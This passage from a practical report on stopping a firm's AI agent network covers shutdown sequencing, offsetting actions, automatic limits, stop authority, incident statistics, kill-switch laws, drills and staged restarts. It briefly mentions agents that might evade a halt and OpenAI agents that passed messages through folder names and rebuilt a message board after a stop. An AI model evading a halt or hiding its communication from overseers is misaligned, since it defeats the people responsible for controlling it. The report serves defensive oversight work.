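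If staff don't know how long an agent needs to finish, they can let it run until the cost of the harm equals the cost of repairs after an interruption, then stop it. If the harm costs €100 a second and repairs would cost €50,000, they would wait up to 500 seconds. If the agent finishes earlier, waiting was cheaper than stopping it immediately. If it does not, the firm pays €50,000 for the harm and €50,000 for repairs, twice the cost of an immediate stop. The firm never pays more than this if the harm continues at a steady rate and the repair cost does not grow. The rule is unsuitable for an agent that could suddenly do something far worse or might use the time to evade the halt.

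The example firm can avoid much of this choice by stopping the orders immediately and the bookkeeping more slowly:

1. Close the gateway to new orders, but leave it open for cancellations and the supplier's replies.
2. Pause the queue and block all new starts, including restarts by the supervisor.
3. Ask the supplier to cancel the 12 orders it has received, quoting their numbers.
4. Give the workers 10 seconds to record the replies.
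5. Revoke the workers' credentials and end their programs, whether or not they have finished.
6. List every order whose outcome is still unknown, so that staff can check it.

Closing the gateway first prevents the 8 extra orders, because four leave every second. The 10 seconds should leave staff far fewer than 20 orders to investigate.

### Offsetting completed steps

A halt does not undo what an agent has finished, so the firm needs offsetting actions, such as a refund for a payment. Suppose a worker agent reserves €500 of the budget, places an order, updates the stock records and emails the warehouse. The firm would usually offset these four steps in reverse order. If it released the budget while the order still stood, another agent could spend the same €500.

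| Completed step | Offsetting action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the warehouse | A correction | Work that staff did after reading the first email |
| Change to the stock records | A correcting entry | Decisions that other agents based on the wrong figure |
| Order | Cancellation or return | Fees, and goods the supplier bought to fill the order |
| Payment | Refund | Charges, and days without the money |
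| Deletion of a file | Restoring a backup | Changes made since the backup, or the whole file if there is none |
| Disclosure of customers' data | None that makes the data secret again | Copies held by people outside the firm |

These actions also need a running program with valid credentials, so a halt that revokes every credential disables the clean-up too. The firm can keep a separate account that can cancel orders and request refunds but cannot buy anything, and the faulty agents should have no access to it. Every offsetting action needs its own request number, since a retry could otherwise refund the same payment twice.

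Some harm is easier to avoid if the agent leaves irreversible steps until late in the task. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds and includes a payment that the firm cannot recover. If the agent pays after 5 seconds, a halt at a random moment comes too late to prevent the payment in about 92 percent of the tasks in progress. If it pays after 55 seconds, the halt comes too late in about 8 percent.

The firm can also delay the step it cannot undo. Suppose its gateway holds every order for 30 minutes before sending it to the supplier. If staff halt the network within 30 minutes of the first unwanted order, the gateway can delete all the unwanted orders before any are sent. Without the delay, as many as 7,200 orders could already have gone out. A warehouse can usually wait half an hour, but that delay would be impractical for share trades or payments at a shop till.

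## Deciding to stop, testing the stop and restarting

Even with a fast halt signal and a good shutdown procedure, a firm can lose most of its money while staff decide whether to use them. In the example network, each minute staff spend deciding adds €120,000 of unwanted orders. Knight Capital had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect its router. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious run did not need to be stopped. A firm can shorten the decision by agreeing in advance which events stop agents automatically and who may order any other stop.

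### Limits that stop agents automatically

Automatic limits suit things a program can count, such as spending, deletions, messages to outsiders or new agents started per minute. People are better at judging events with several possible explanations, such as a puzzled call from a supplier. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, recommends defining triggers as observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Staff can recognise such an event without first agreeing how serious it is.

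A strict limit stops faults early but interrupts more legitimate work. Suppose the example firm wants to limit hourly spending on any one product, and its records show how often ordinary buying would have exceeded each possible limit. It expects two real faults a year and treats each unwanted €500 order as a complete loss. When spending on a product exceeds the limit, the gateway stops all purchasing, because the same fault may be affecting other products. A false stop lasts ten minutes while staff check, delaying 2,400 orders at a cost of €5 each.

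| Automatic limit | False stops a year | Cost of false stops | Cost of two faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 50 | €600,000 | €40,000 | €640,000 |
| €60,000 | 10 | €120,000 | €120,000 | €240,000 |
| €200,000 | 2 | €24,000 | €400,000 | €424,000 |
| None; staff stop the orders after 30 minutes | 0 | €0 | €7.2 million | €7.2 million |

The €60,000 limit is the cheapest, but even the most expensive of the three limits costs less than a tenth as much as relying on staff. The number of faults is the least reliable estimate, because serious faults are rare. Still, the €60,000 limit costs less than the €200,000 limit unless the firm expects fewer than about seven faults in ten years.

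Which limit is cheapest also depends on how long staff take to clear a false alarm. If they took one minute instead of ten, the €20,000 limit would be cheapest at €100,000 a year, compared with €132,000 for the €60,000 limit. A firm that wants stricter limits should therefore first find a faster way to recognise false alarms.

### Who may order a wider stop

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and became trapped in the steps. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but according to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Letting everyone stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will, so a firm also needs a named person on each shift who is responsible for stopping it.

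The example firm could divide authority as follows. The incident lead is the person on each shift who is in charge of emergencies.

| Stop | Who may order it without approval | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| All purchasing | The gateway, when a product passes its limit, or anyone on duty in purchasing or engineering | 240 orders a minute |
| Every agent that shares a model or credential with the faulty one | The incident lead | Other departments' work |
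| Everything the firm runs at its cloud provider | The head of operations or a named deputy | Most of the business |

Closing the gateway to new orders stops the unwanted ones, which gives senior staff time to consider a wider stop. If neither the head of operations nor the deputy answers within a few minutes, their authority should pass to the incident lead. The firm should also make clear that it will not punish anyone for a false stop made in good faith.

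A wider stop often depends on another company. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions to settle before ordering such a stop, including who controls the mechanism, how to contact them and how to verify that the stop worked. The firm can answer these questions in advance and keep the phone numbers with the table.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez drew his cases from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classify the other 1,400. Each system recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the AI, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had set in advance and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

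In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was occurring. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count. The 241 stops came from:

- the company responsible, in 76 cases;
- a government agency or other executive order, in 58;
- a court, in 41;
- a platform or cloud provider, in 34;
- an automatic control inside the system, in 32.

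In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. Perez asked whether those 632 cases lacked the technology for a stop or the legal or institutional authority to use one.

| Kind of case | Cases | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 143 | 90% | 10% |
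| Harm from information | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| *The same 632 cases by autonomy* | | | |
| Systems that do not act on their own | 538 | 87% | 13% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
| Systems that act with little supervision | 35 | 14% | 86% |

Perez concludes that stopping AI is mainly a legal problem for most harms, but that autonomous systems usually lack the technology to stop them. The second conclusion is the relevant one for a firm running its own agents, because the firm already has the authority to stop them. It is also less certain, because Perez's autonomous category includes self-driving cars and robots. Of the 30 cases in that category that lacked the technology, only six involved software agents.

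The classification has weaknesses too. The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but Perez's statistics imply that they would have agreed about 63 percent of the time by chance, because most incidents had no stop. They agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. Models trained on similar material can make the same mistake, so their agreement is limited evidence that a classification is correct.

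The split between missing authority and missing technology also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms. He counted them as cases of missing authority, although he accepts that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. The database contains reported incidents, so it probably misses many cases in which a quick stop prevented the harm. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a firm's own halt will fail.

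### What the law requires and proposes

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" for halting high-risk systems, does not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the example firm's purchasing network probably falls outside them.

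Seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

California has so far produced only proposals. In an executive order of 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies whether developers of the most advanced models should have to build in an emergency shutoff that outsiders can test, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the order did not itself require a shutoff. The order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

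The recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refused to act. Legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations from 7 December.

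A Democrat and a Republican introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two later bills: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards institute develop standards for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act, another kill-switch bill. On 19 November, three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to Bureau of AI.

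None of these proposals was law in late November. Federal bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The proposals leave much of the practical work undone. Bureau of AI points out that terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" do not specify what evidence would justify a shutdown. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, object that the proposals address who decides but neglect how to carry out the decision. They studied cutting a data centre's electricity as a last resort and concluded that American officials could not lawfully do it fast enough. Officials might also not know where the system was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

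### A drill with one region cut off and one copy out of date

A firm can find out how long its halt takes by sending harmless, marked actions through the network and seeing when they stop. The example firm could run the drill as follows:

1. Choose a marked action for each route, such as an order for a product code that the supplier has agreed to discard, or a change to a test entry in the stock records.
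2. Send one marked action a second by every route, and number them in sequence.
3. Disconnect the second region from the control system, but leave its route to the supplier open.
4. Stop the stock database from refreshing its copy of the agents' permissions.
5. Trigger the halt with the same control that staff would use in an emergency.
6. Keep sending marked actions for longer than the longest delay the design allows.
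7. Record when each enforcement point accepted its last marked action, and compare the gateways' logs with the supplier's.

The numbers make it possible to count the actions that got through after the halt, even if the clocks in different places disagree. Every control has to treat a marked test action like a real one until the final step. If the gateway recognised test orders and handled them separately, the drill would measure only that separate handling.

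Suppose each region has its own gateway, which works under a 30-second lease, and the database should reject changes once its copy of the permissions is 5 minutes old. A drill might give these invented results:

| Enforcement point | Condition | Longest delay the design allows | Last marked action accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region's gateway | Normal | 2 seconds | 1 second after the halt |
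| Second region's gateway | Cut off from the control system | 31 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Stock database | Copy of permissions not refreshed | 300 seconds | 540 seconds |

Orders stopped within half a minute, but agents could still change the stock records for nine minutes. The logs show that the database restarted after four minutes, treated its saved copy as new and used it for another five minutes. A drill with every connection working would not have revealed this fault.

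A single drill can also show an unusually short delay if a program checks for a halt at intervals. A worker that checks every 60 seconds might stop after 5 seconds because its next check was due. To have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one delay above 54 seconds, the firm would have to test one worker 22 times. Sending marked actions through all 40 workers in one drill gives an even better chance, if the workers check at different times.

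The firm should also run some drills without warning the staff on duty, because it can't otherwise measure how long they take to notice the alarm and decide whether to stop. If they need four minutes, a faster gateway will make little difference. Bureau of AI suggests holding a discussion exercise before a live drill, and recording failures as well as successes. A ten-minute live drill at full load would delay 2,400 orders at a cost of €12,000, so the firm might hold most of its drills in quiet hours.

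### Cloudflare's kill switch, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. It had often used its kill switch to turn off misbehaving rules in its firewall, which checks web requests for attacks. On 5 December 2025, the switch caused an outage of about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for roughly 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

Cloudflare (2025) explained that it was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The protection required the firewall to hold more of each request in memory, a change Cloudflare was introducing gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so engineers followed their standard procedure and turned it off with the kill switch.

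Firewall rules typically block, log or skip a request. The testing tool used a rule with a different action, "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Nobody had ever applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later step failed because it needed results from the second set of rules and there were none. The affected websites then returned errors for almost every request.

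| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The command to turn off the tool begins to spread |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers begin reversing the command |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The command and its reversal each spread within about a minute, and most of the outage passed between the alerts and the reversal. A kill switch needs to act quickly, but that speed left no time to notice the error on a few servers before it reached the rest. The bug had been in the code for years. A trial on one server would probably have exposed it, but only on a server where the bug could occur. Cloudflare's newer software, written in another programming language, did not have the bug.

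The example firm should therefore test each way of stopping against each kind of work. If it has four ways to stop its agents (closing the gateway, pausing the queue, revoking tokens and ending programs) and the agents do three kinds of work (placing orders, running scheduled jobs and starting helpers), it has 12 combinations to test. It should repeat the tests on every version of the software still in use. Cloudflare later reported that it had made configuration changes safer and revised its emergency procedures.

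### Confirming that everything has stopped

After a halt, staff cannot confirm that the network has stopped just by asking each agent whether it is idle. Worker 17 might truthfully answer yes, and then receive a message that one of its helpers had already sent. Dijkstra and Scholten solved this problem in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980), for work that spreads from a single starting point. In the example network, the firm's control system would be the starting point:

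1. The control system sends the orchestrator its task. From then on, every program counts the messages it has sent that the receiver has not yet acknowledged.
2. When a program without a parent receives a message, it records the sender as its parent and starts work. It holds back its acknowledgement.
3. When a program that already has a parent receives another message, it acknowledges that message at once.
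4. When a program has finished its work and its count is zero, it acknowledges its parent's message and no longer has a parent.
5. When the control system's count returns to zero, all the work has ended and no message is still travelling.

Suppose the orchestrator gives worker 17 a task, and worker 17 passes parts of it to two helpers. Its count is two. When the first helper finishes and acknowledges, the count drops to one. Worker 17 has no work of its own left, but it cannot acknowledge the orchestrator's message yet. The second helper then sends it a question. Worker 17 acknowledges the question and answers it, and the helper acknowledges the answer. Once the second helper finishes, worker 17's count falls to zero and it acknowledges the orchestrator, which can then acknowledge the control system.

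The method works because a message in transit keeps its sender's count above zero. The sender and every program above it therefore withhold their acknowledgements, so the control system's count cannot reach zero too early.

The method needs one acknowledgement for every message, and the programs must keep their counts from the start, because staff cannot reconstruct them during an emergency. Ordinary code, not the AI model, should do the counting. A worker that rejects a task because of the halt must still acknowledge the task.

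If a worker crashes or the network loses an acknowledgement, the control system's count never reaches zero. This is inconvenient but safe, because staff get no confirmation rather than a false one. They can check that worker's machine directly or wait for its lease to expire. The counts leave out anything not sent as a counted message, such as a scheduled job, an order at the supplier or a note in a shared file, so staff have to check these separately. OpenAI's agents, for example, wrote messages into folder names and could have communicated this way without affecting any count.

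### Restarting in stages

OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July 2026 before its incident leaders understood the agents' message board, and agents built a new one the next day. Before restarting, a firm should be able to explain what went wrong and show that the same conditions no longer exist.

The example firm would then have to clear what the old agents left behind. It should copy the 300 queued tasks for the investigation, delete them from the queue, and have the orchestrator create new ones from the corrected stock figure. If staff do not know whether an order went through, they should ask the supplier, and any retry should carry the original number. Staff should also remove old scheduled jobs, issue new credentials and raise the lowest token version that the gateway accepts. The firm should wait 15 minutes for the old tokens to expire before reopening its agents' routes to services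 that do not check the version.

It could then bring the workers back in four stages:

| Stage | Workers | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A person has approved 20 orders before they left the gateway |
| 2 | 10 | Staff have found no fault in 60 more orders held at the gateway |
| 3 | 20, in one region | An hour has passed without an alarm |
| 4 | 40 | Normal work resumes |

The first stage would expose a fault that affects every order, but not necessarily a rarer one. If 5 percent of orders were still wrong, checking 20 would reveal at least one bad order only about 64 percent of the time. Checking 60 raises the chance to about 95 percent, and ten workers produce that many orders in a minute. Restarting in stages also avoids the surge that delayed Google Cloud's recovery in its last region.

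One person should be able to stop the network, but restarting it should require approval from two. The incident lead can confirm that the halt was complete and that staff have cleared the old work, and the head of purchasing can confirm that the new tasks are correct. Both are needed because the purchasing department is under pressure to resume buying and the incident lead may not recognise a wrong order. If an alarm sounds at any stage, the gateway should close again, and both should approve before the firm returns to the first stage.
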